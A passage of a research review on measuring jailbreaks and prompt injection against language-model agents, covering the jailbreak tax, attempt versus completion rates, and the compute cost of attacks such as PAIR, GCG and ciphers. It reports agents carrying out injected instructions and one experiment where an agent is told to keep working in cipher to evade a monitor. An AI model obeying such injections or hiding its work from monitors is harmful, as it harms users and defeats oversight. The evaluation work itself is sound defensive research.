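A correct answer is never a refusal, so the chance of getting one is the chance of getting any answer times the chance that an answer is correct. Rearranging the definition of the tax gives $\text{JailUtil} = \text{BaseUtil}\times(1-\text{JTax})$, and therefore

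$$\Pr[A(f,p)=y] = \text{JailSucc}\times\text{BaseUtil}\times(1-\text{JTax}).$$

The left side is the rate of correct forbidden answers, which is what an attacker wants. Llama 3.1 70B has a baseline of 93.9% on the grade-school problems. Suppose one jailbreak gets through 90% of the time with a tax of 92%, and another gets through only 20% of the time with no tax. The first yields correct answers to about 7% of the questions and the second to about 19%, so ranking them by attack success alone would put them in the wrong order.

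The identity also shows why a tester needs the baseline, $f_{\text{base}}$, to tell whether a jailbreak reduced a model's ability. The imaginary chatbot that complied with 90 of 100 requests and wrote working code for 10 has a success rate of 90% and a jailbroken utility of 11%. It may never have been able to program, or the jailbreak may have made it worse.

One weakness in the definition is that the two utilities can cover different questions. Baseline utility averages over all the questions, while jailbroken utility averages over only those the jailbroken model answers. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems, and when jailbroken it answers 40 of those 80, 36 of them correctly. Jailbroken utility is 90%, so the formula gives a tax of −12.5%, even though the jailbreak made the model fail 4 problems it could otherwise solve. The identity still holds, but the tax partly reflects which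 questions the model answered. Computing the baseline on the same 40 questions would fix this.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, uses a similar product in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. The paper defines "effective dangerous capabilities" as accuracy times compliance, and finds that this product grows with model size across Llama 3 models once their safeguards are removed. It measures accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions and compliance on open-ended versions of the more dangerous ones. The product therefore estimates the rate of correct dangerous answers only if accuracy is similar on both sets of questions.

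### Which jailbreaks cost accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks, some of which hardly reduced accuracy. Adding a line to the system prompt that cancelled the ban restored the 70B model's full ability in maths and biology. Fine-tuning the refusals away preserved most of that ability, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an AI answering forbidden questions. These results show that the induced refusals hadn't destroyed the underlying ability. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't edit its system prompt and usually can't fine-tune it, so many-shot jailbreaking is the most relevant of the three to attacks by such users.

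The most damaging jailbreak was PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request until the target answers. It cut the 70B model's accuracy on the grade-school problems by 91%, from about 94% to about 8%. The largest loss Nikolić and colleagues report for any jailbreak is 92%. TAP, a related method that explores several lines of rewriting, was also among the most damaging.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link overall between a jailbreak's success rate and its tax. On the grade-school problems, TAP and GCG, the string-appending attack from the 2023 comparison, had similar success rates, but TAP reduced accuracy far more. On the biology questions, PAIR and fine-tuning also had similar success rates but very different taxes. Many-shot had a low tax but succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions.

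For most jailbreaks, the jailbreak tax was about as high on the 405B model as on the 8B and 70B models. Harder problems did not consistently increase it. On the hardest MATH level, PAIR reduced the 70B model's accuracy by more than 80%, while TAP and a jailbreak that translates the request into another language each reduced it by more than 40%. But PAIR and TAP reduced accuracy most on the grade-school problems.

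Jailbreak taxes were much lower on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one model that refused because of its own safety training. PAIR and TAP bypassed its refusals on over 99% of EvilMath problems, and the largest tax from any jailbreak was 26%. The errors could be subtle. In one problem about drug shipments, the model had to work out how much more one smuggler earned than another after several raises. It solved the harmless version correctly, answering 20 kilograms. After a many-shot jailbreak, it gave a detailed solution to the drug version but applied some of the raises wrongly and answered 7.

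Someone asking for dangerous instructions would have no answer key to catch a mistake like that. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026, which gives a jailbreak a lower score for "capability gain" if an attacker needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work.

### Anthropic's study of newer models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards for its bug bounty programme or for government and other red-teaming organisations, and the rest came mainly from published research. Nineteen were ciphers, which encode the question so the model must decode it before answering. The others used methods such as role-play and misleading instructions. All 28 apply a fixed template, so none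 needs a language model to rewrite the request.

The questions came from five multiple-choice tests:

- the biology part of WMDP;
- ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols;
- a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT);
- CloningScenarios, on multi-step DNA cloning;
- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Models answer these questions without a jailbreak, so the team did not have to induce refusals. They ran each test with and without each jailbreak and compared the scores.

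They also asked every question in ten ways. Some prompts wanted an immediate answer, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one told the model to decode the text first. For each combination of model, test and jailbreak, they kept the score of the best prompting strategy:

$$\text{relative loss} = 1-\frac{\max_{s}\ \text{accuracy with the jailbreak and strategy } s}{\max_{s}\ \text{accuracy without a jailbreak and with strategy } s}$$

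The published accuracies give these average losses over the 28 jailbreaks, as percentages of the baseline:

| Model | WMDP | ProtocolQA | VCT | Cloning | GPQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 39 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 18 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 11.4 |
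| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 6 | 7.7 |

"Maximum thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it answers. Much of the remaining 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios; without it, the mean would be 3.5%. The CloningScenarios scores are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the test has only 33 questions, so each would be worth about three points. Its protocols are also long, and encoding them produces very long prompts. The median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens (short chunks of text) to a CloningScenarios question, compared with about 2,200 for GPQA. Across all the tests, jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69).

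CloningScenarios also shows that the tax can mislead on its own, because it can rise even when the attacker is better off. Maximum thinking raised the jailbroken Opus 4.6's accuracy on this test from 62.7% to 73.2%. Its relative loss still grew from 17% to 25%, because the baseline rose even more, from 75.8% to 97.0%. On all five tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

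Jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more on tests that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured a test's need for reasoning by how much an unjailbroken model's accuracy rose when it reasoned before answering. The gain was 1 point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall, and 25 points on GPQA. When jailbroken, the models lost an average of 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

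In a preliminary experiment, the loss was much larger for an agent, a system that works through a long task by itself with tools such as web search. The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. The same model lost 8–15% on the question-and-answer tests. The agent's losses across the jailbreaks ranged from 1.7%, for a simple letter-substitution cipher, to 75.6%.

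This 40% is hard to interpret. By default, the agent decoded the task once and then worked in plain text, which a monitoring system would easily notice. Zhu and colleagues therefore instructed it to keep working in cipher, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The loss thus includes the difficulty of working in cipher, yet the agent's work would still not have escaped a monitor. An attacker with more time might also find a better way to adapt these jailbreaks to agents. According to Nikolić and colleagues, an earlier benchmark of harmful agent tasks, AgentHarm, showed little loss but used only one jailbreak.

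### Why the two studies disagree

The gap between 92% and 7.7% overstates the disagreement between the two studies, because 92% is the worst-case loss for one jailbreak and 7.7% is the average loss over 28 jailbreaks on a much stronger model. Small Claude models had similar losses in both studies, at most 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5.

The two studies also cover almost separate ranges of ability. On the WMDP biology questions, the Llama models had baselines of 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8%, while the Claude models' baselines ranged from 82.2% (Haiku 4.5) to 89.9%. The tax may change little up to about the level of Haiku 4.5 and fall after that. Ciphers give a reason to expect this, since a model that cannot decode a question cannot use its knowledge to answer it. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode several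 ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Model ability alone probably doesn't explain PAIR's enormous jailbreak tax. I think the most important difference between the studies is whether the jailbreak rewrites the question. A cipher changes how a question looks but keeps all the information in it, so a better model can recover more. A rewrite can permanently lose information, so that even a perfect model would answer the wrong question. In an example from FAR.AI, PAIR turned a request about which symptoms to report to a doctor to get amphetamines into a question about how a fictional character in need of relief might explain their struggles convincingly. If PAIR did the same to maths problems, that would explain both the size of the tax and why using larger Llama models didn't help.

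It may also account for the smaller loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a system prompt bans all maths, a rewriter has to hide that the question is a maths problem, and can easily lose the problem in doing so. With EvilMath, it only has to make the references to bombs sound harmless.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to change only the context around the question, though a language model may not follow such an instruction reliably. The translation jailbreak should keep most of a question's content, yet accuracy fell sharply on hard maths when it was used. Giving PAIR's final prompts to the model without induced refusals would test the explanation directly. If that model did just as badly, the prompts would be causing the loss of accuracy.

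The baseline and jailbroken scores both use the best of ten prompting strategies. Doing this only for the jailbroken scores could have made the Claude models' losses look artificially small. On GPQA, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored 59.1% when asked for an immediate answer and 92.4% with the best strategy, and its average jailbroken score was 87.3%. If the baseline had used only the immediate answer, jailbreaks would have seemed to improve the model's score by 28 points.

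The ten strategies explain a little of the gap between the studies. Telling the model to decode the text first helps far more when the jailbreak encodes the text, and the ETH Zurich team did not search for the best wording as Zhu and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues estimate that using a single fixed strategy would understate retained ability by several points for most jailbreaks, which is far too little to explain the difference between 92% and 7.7%. Their method also somewhat favours the attacker, because they used the answer key to pick the best strategy, while a real attacker would have to find it by practising on harmless questions.

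Differences in how the studies treat refusals cannot explain the lower losses at Anthropic. Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all questions, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer. In the ETH Zurich study's notation, their loss is $1-\text{JailSucc}\times(1-\text{JTax})$, which is at least as large as $\text{JTax}$ when $\text{JTax}$ is between 0 and 1. Excluding refusals could therefore only have lowered their losses.

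Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks on questions the models would have answered anyway, so they measured the loss of capability separately from whether a jailbreak gets through. PAIR, by contrast, had to keep rewriting a question until a model stopped refusing, and each rewrite could damage the question. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current filters, so the average loss across all of them is a poor guide to what a successful attacker would lose. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Zhu and colleagues consider the strongest attack on those filters, reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2%.

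Anthropic tested its own models and withheld the full jailbreak templates to prevent misuse, which makes the study hard for outsiders to repeat. The result makes its newer models look capable, but it is also inconvenient for the company, because Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax to argue that a model is safe. That conclusion seems right to me for the strongest models, at least for questions with short answers. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, and neither study tried a rewriting attack on a model as strong as Opus 4.6.

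### Multiple-choice tests as a proxy for dangerous ability

Both studies used harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Models rarely refuse WMDP questions, so a tester can measure what a model knows separately from its willingness to help with something dangerous. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also takes advantage of this.

Guessing limits how large a tax the multiple-choice biology questions can show. With four options, a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 25%. Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline of 79.2% on these questions, so losing all its knowledge would register as a tax of only 68%. In the grade-school problems, the model must produce a number, so a guess is almost always wrong and the tax can approach 100%. This may explain part of the difference between the maths and biology results.

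The real floor seems to be higher than 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without dangerous biology texts, gave three other models only the answer options from WMDP's biology questions, and they chose correctly 50–55% of the time. All three got the same 405 of 1,273 questions (32%) right, so these questions contain clues that have little to do with biology.

This matters for the Anthropic study because five of its ten prompting strategies left the answer options in plain text, even when a cipher disguised the question. A model that understood nothing of the question could still have used the clues in the options. Haiku 4.5's average jailbroken score on WMDP was 55.1%, close to what the three models scored from the options alone. If Haiku 4.5's own floor, meaning its score from the options alone, is about 52%, then the jailbreaks removed 27 of the 30 points that depended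 on reading the question, a loss of 90% rather than 33%. This estimate is rough because the floor comes from other models and refusals can push a score below it. The same adjustment raises the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking from 2.3% to about 5.5%, so the strongest model still kept most of its ability. The high floor may also partly explain why scores appeared to fall less on WMDP than on GPQA.

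Researchers can lower the floor by removing the 405 questions, or by hiding the answer options and comparing the probability the model assigns to each. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing the questions reduced accuracy from 72.4% to 64.6%. Hiding the options reduced it to 46.3%, on a set that excluded questions that make no sense without them.

Even a perfect exam would measure only a model's knowledge, but the danger depends on what a person can do with its answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Some of the tasks came from the virology test that Zhu and colleagues used.

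Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to complete tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other also had leading language models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

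The models did well on biology benchmarks, but they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. They were more useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Too few people finished the whole sequence to rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

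## Agents that obey a hidden instruction but cannot carry it out

An AI agent has to carry out an injected instruction itself, so the success of a prompt injection depends on the agent's skill. Suppose a comment on a web page tells an agent to delete its user's project. The agent has to find the settings page, press the right buttons and confirm the deletion. If it fails at any of these steps, the project remains, and a test that only checks whether the project still exists gives this agent the same score as one that ignored the comment.

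The jailbreak tax measures how much ability a model loses when it is attacked. Many agents never had the ability to carry out the hidden instruction, and testers can easily mistake their failure for robustness.

### Task success beside attack success

People who test agents usually report both how well the agent does its job and how often attacks succeed. The practice largely goes back to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a smaller set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks and goals within each environment gives 629 attack cases. After each run, code rather than a language-model judge checks the simulated accounts to see what the agent did.

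Debenedetti and colleagues report three rates. Task success without an attack is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody interferes. Task success under attack is the share of attack cases in which it solves the user's task and the attack has no side effects. Attack success is the share in which it fulfils the attacker's goal. These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
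|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |

Judged on attack success alone, Command R+ was the safest of the ten models, but it also failed three-quarters of its ordinary tasks. Across all ten, the correlation between task success without an attack and attack success is about 0.73. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works. GPT-4o had the same trouble with one hard goal, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and also emailing the user's personal information to the attacker. It often did one of the two but never both. Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often, so something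 other than inability was protecting it.

AgentDojo's three rates remain more useful than its results. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, still uses all three. But the results in the table come from a fixed message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first, and some newer defences stop nearly all of the benchmark's attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, has an attack success rate of only 1.9% on AgentDojo. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with harder tasks and attacks, that rate is more than four times as high, and the model's task success under attack falls from about 80% to 53.4%.

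Reporting task success also shows when a defence stops attacks by disabling the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites an AgentDyn evaluation of CaMeL, a defence that needs separate policies for each set of tasks. Attack success and task success were both zero for every model, and task success was zero even without an attack.

### Scoring the attempt and the outcome separately

Low task success can mean that an agent is too weak to carry out an attack, but it doesn't show whether the agent tried. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures whether the agent tried directly. The benchmark runs web agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, who can post a comment or report an issue but can't alter the page. The benchmark combines each of 21 attacker goals with two simple user tasks and two styles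 of injection, for a total of 84 cases.

Each run gets two security scores. GPT-4o judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task. A fixed rule then checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal achieved | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, instruction hierarchy | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
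| GPT-4o, text version of pages | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| o1, instruction hierarchy | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Instruction hierarchy is a defence in which the developer trains the model to give the lowest priority to text from web pages and other tools. With this defence, no attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded, but injections diverted the agent in more than half the cases, and it completed fewer than a third of the user's tasks. A tester who looked only at whether attacks succeeded would wrongly conclude that the defence was perfect. In a different set-up without the defence, the same model completed 75% of user tasks, injections diverted it in 34.5% of cases, and two of 84 attacks succeeded.

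Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that after following an injection, it often clicked on irrelevant things, even when its written reasoning showed it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. At other times it returned to the user's task.

An attempt means that the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal, and a completion means that it achieves the goal. If every completion begins with an attempt, then

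$$\text{completion rate} = \text{attempt rate}\times\Pr(\text{completion}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

Multiplying the attempt rate by the share of attempts completed gives an overall completion rate of 0.857 × 0.19 ≈ 0.167 for o1 and 0.536 × 0.07 ≈ 0.036 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The o1 agent attempted more attacks and completed a larger share of them. Training an agent to ignore injections should reduce the attempt rate, while general improvements in skill raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. The overall completion rate alone can hide a change in either factor. When Evtimov and colleagues moved o1's description of its tools from one privileged part of the prompt to another, attempts fell from 85.7% to 58.3% of cases, but completions fell only from 14 cases to 13.

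### Attempts and completions on a full desktop

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop as a person would. The test computer runs Linux and connects to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service, where the attacker plants instructions. Nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four combinations of wording give 864 cases.

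In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to reach the page with the injection. Liao and colleagues therefore started each agent on that page in their main test, so that poor navigation wouldn't be counted as resistance to the attack. They used a script to check whether the attack succeeded and GPT-4o to judge whether the agent attempted it. They ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded.

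| Agent | Attempt rate | Completion rate | Completions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 65% |
| Operator, user stops flagged actions | 14.1% | 7.6% | 54% |

The last column is the completion rate divided by the attempt rate. It is only a rough guide to a single run because the completion rate counts the best of three runs.

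Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted fewer attacks than its predecessor but completed more, so at least on this test it was better at resisting injections but also more dangerous when attacked.

Attack success depended heavily on the difficulty of the attacker's goal. No agent stole files through the forum or the file-sharing service, though GPT-4o attempted 88% of the thefts through the forum and 73% of those through file sharing. To steal a file, the agent has to find it, extract its contents and post them somewhere, whereas damaging data may take a single command. In the chat service, where sending things is easy, up to 33% of thefts succeeded.

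### Similar success rates with different causes

Liao and colleagues also ran 50 cases from the beginning, so that each agent had to find its own way to the injected page. They later added newer Claude models and classified the outcomes by hand. Their counts give the following results for four computer-use agents:

| Agent | Cases | Reached the injection | Attempted the attack | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
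| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 35 | 32 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 44 | 39 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Opus 4 attempted 30 of 50 attacks (60%) and completed 24 of those 30 (80%), so its overall completion rate was 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%. Opus 4.6, the more capable agent, attempted only 25 (50%) but completed them all, for an overall rate of 50%. The difference of one completed attack is not statistically meaningful, but the fall in attempts did not make the user any safer.

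The improvement in resistance is larger than these attempt rates suggest. Opus 4 never reached the injection in 11 cases, so it had no chance to resist it. Of the 39 injections it did reach, it acted on 77%, compared with 50% for Opus 4.6. An end-to-end test therefore needs another factor:

$$\text{completion rate} = \Pr(\text{reach})\times\Pr(\text{attempt}\mid\text{reach})\times\Pr(\text{completion}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

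Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 both have a completion rate of exactly 50%, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on 91% of the injections it reached, and often only its mistakes protected the user. Opus 4.6 made no such mistakes. It recognised half of the injections as attacks and carried on with the user's task. The usual attack success rate would not show this difference to a company choosing between the two models.

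These percentages are high partly because Liao and colleagues picked the 50 cases in which attacks had worked best in the main test. They are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

### Whether newer agents attempt less or complete more

In this test, 83% of attacks on Opus 4.5 were completed, yet it was the most robust of 13 models in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.5% of attacks on it succeeded in the competition, compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two figures for Opus 4.5 measure different things, because the competition counted every try by 464 people of mixed skill, and an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to succeed. Even so, participants achieved 13 of the 37 attacker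 goals against Opus 4.5 at least once.

Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With so few models, this could easily be chance. The more capable Claude 4.5 models were more robust than the less capable ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 8.5% and Kimi K2 had one of 4.8%, despite similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a developer's training methods matter more than general capability.

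The relationship between capability and attack success may also depend on whether the tester counts attempts or completions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that work through a command line. A language-model judge decided whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, so its rate is close to an attempt rate. Scripts checked for concrete results, such as stolen files or altered passwords. Eighteen of the models also did the same tasks without an attack, with success measured by test scripts. In the published figures, this task success has almost no correlation with the judge's rate (0.03) but a moderate one with the scripts' attack success rate (0.53). More capable agents were about as likely as weaker ones to be influenced by an injection, but they tended to complete the attack more often.

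This evidence is suggestive at best. The correlation of 0.53 falls to 0.44 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest attack success rate. The judge also missed some attacks, and gave a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.4 where the scripts gave 19.6%.

The same difference is clearer in individual models. The judge found that injections influenced the small model Llama 3.2 3B in 29.9% of runs, but the scripts detected completed attacks in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the rates were 26.3% and 25.8%. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a necessary part of the job. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user might have seen nothing wrong.

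The judge's lowest rate was 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut its runs short. Stopping an agent partway through an attack can make it look as safe as one that refused to start.

Other tests from 2026 give a mixed picture of whether agents are getting better at resisting:

- *CAVEAT* (2026) put agents on shopping sites designed to steer them away from the best purchase. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, while GPT-5.6 Sol made it 51.7% of the time, and 90.0% with high effort.
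- *Bad Memory* (2026) planted instructions in files that coding agents use as memory. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus ever leaked credentials, though weaker models did. But GPT-5.5 followed an instruction to promote a brand in all ten trials, compared with four for the older GPT-5.2.
- *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control physical equipment. Attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time against GPT-6 Sol and 80.0% against GPT-6.1 Terra, and no agent refused. The paper attributes such differences to more capable agents being more likely to finish a harmful task.

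Newer agents clearly complete more of what they attempt. Whether they attempt less depends on the developer and on how obviously harmful the instruction is. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), attackers who had up to 64 tries at each task got Claude Sonnet 5 to give a manipulated answer in 40.6% of cases, but to change something in an application in only 7.9%. The agent may be more careful with actions than with answers, or it may find the actions harder, and we can't tell which from completion rates alone.

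### Whether failed attempts should count

One objection to the attempt rate is that it counts harm that never happened, since only completed attacks delete projects or empty bank accounts. Completion is also easier to verify, because identifying an attempt usually requires a judge to interpret the agent's behaviour. Some attempts end because the agent reconsiders, as GPT-4o sometimes did in WASP, and it seems unfair to count those as security failures.

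However, an attempt rate helps predict what a more capable successor would do. The RedTeamCUA counts allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on 91% of the injections it reached, so an equally obedient successor that never got lost or made a mistake would complete about 91% of the attacks. Opus 4.5 completed 83%, much closer to this prediction than to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50%. The prediction failed for Opus 4.6 because it had become much better at recognising injections. An attempt rate therefore helps predict how often attacks will succeed if skill improves and resistance doesn't, which is the case a developer should worry about before releasing a more capable model.

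Failed attempts can also do damage. An agent that books the expensive hotel but forgets to email the user's details has still spent the user's money. Even when nothing irreversible happens, the agent may do worse at the user's own task. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its task success fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

The completion rate is the better measure of immediate harm from a product on sale today, but the attempt rate matters more when deciding whether a safeguard will still work next year. Testers can make the attempt rate less dependent on a judge. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a "relaxed" success rate on AgentDojo, which also counts failed attempts at the harmful action, such as those where the agent filled in the details wrongly.

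Testers can also check whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal at all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo lets them give the agent that goal as an ordinary user request. For example, if the agent can't send money even when its user asks, its failure to send money to an attacker isn't evidence of robustness.

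## Attack cost in computation and in queries

An attack success rate (ASR) over ten tries counts every try equally, even though one try may consist of pasting a ready-made template around a request while another takes more than a hundred passes through the target model to improve a string of characters. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by how much computation they use.

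The idea of measuring an attacker's effort comes from computer security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computation an attacker needs to break it. Suppose one model writes a defamatory article on the first request, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, although the second took ten times as many tries.

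### The arithmetic in one step

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. When a language model processes a token, each of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens therefore costs roughly

$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL.$$

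A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 3.5 trillion operations (3.5 TFLOPs) to process 250 tokens. This processing is called a forward pass. GCG, the string-appending attack, also needs a backward pass, which calculates how changes to the input would affect the output and takes about twice as much computation.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested GCG, PAIR and a template attack called JailBroken. Every step of each attack produces one reply from the target model and one verdict from a judge, Llama 3.1 8B. JailBroken simply wraps the request in one of eight templates, chosen at random, so each step costs

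$$c_{\text{JB}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J,$$

where $N_M$ and $N_J$ are the sizes of the target and the judge, $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the reply and $L_J$ is the length of the judge's input. PAIR also pays for the model that rewrites the request, which has $N_A$ parameters and handles $L_A$ tokens:

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{JB}} + 2N_A L_A.$$

GCG makes one backward pass to find promising changes to its string, then tries out 128 of them on the target:

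$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128+3)\times 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + c_{\text{JB}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus the string. The 3 stands for the backward pass, which counts as two forward passes plus a 50% allowance for overheads.

### From steps to a risk-compute curve

Each attack had up to ten steps per request and stopped at the first success. For a limit of $\lambda$ steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate the share of the $n$ requests on which the attack has succeeded, which they call risk, and the average computation spent per request:

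$$R(\lambda)=\frac{\text{number of requests broken within } \lambda \text{ steps}}{n}, \qquad \bar{C}(\lambda)=\frac{K_1+K_2+\dots+K_n}{n}.$$

Here $K_i$ is the total cost of the steps that the attack runs on request $i$. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, and otherwise runs all $\lambda$ steps. Plotting $R$ against $\bar{C}$ as $\lambda$ increases gives the risk-compute curve.

Two numbers summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation per request at the smallest limit for which the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If it never gets that far, the value is infinity. Average efficiency is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation:

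$$\text{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar{C}_{\max}}\int R\, d\bar{C}.$$

As printed, this formula gives the average height of the curve, a unitless number between 0 and 1. The published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they presumably involve a further division by the amount of computation.

For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the results on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, were:

| Attack | ASR after 10 steps | Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | Average efficiency (thousandths of risk per TFLOP) |
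|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 | 13.6 |
| JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 | 1.3 |

PAIR and JailBroken have nearly equal ASRs, but PAIR needed 1.7 times as much computation as JailBroken to reach 50% risk, and GCG needed more than 17 times as much. However, GCG ran for only ten steps here, whereas Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 in their 2023 comparison with Generation Exploitation. Its 73% ASR is therefore weak evidence of what it can achieve in a longer run.

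### Training stages and kinds of harm

Tulu 3 is a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four 8-billion-parameter versions. The base model was trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then taught it to imitate example answers, preference training (DPO) taught it to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning (RLVR) rewarded it on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets.

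| Stage | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | ∞ (31%) | ∞ (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
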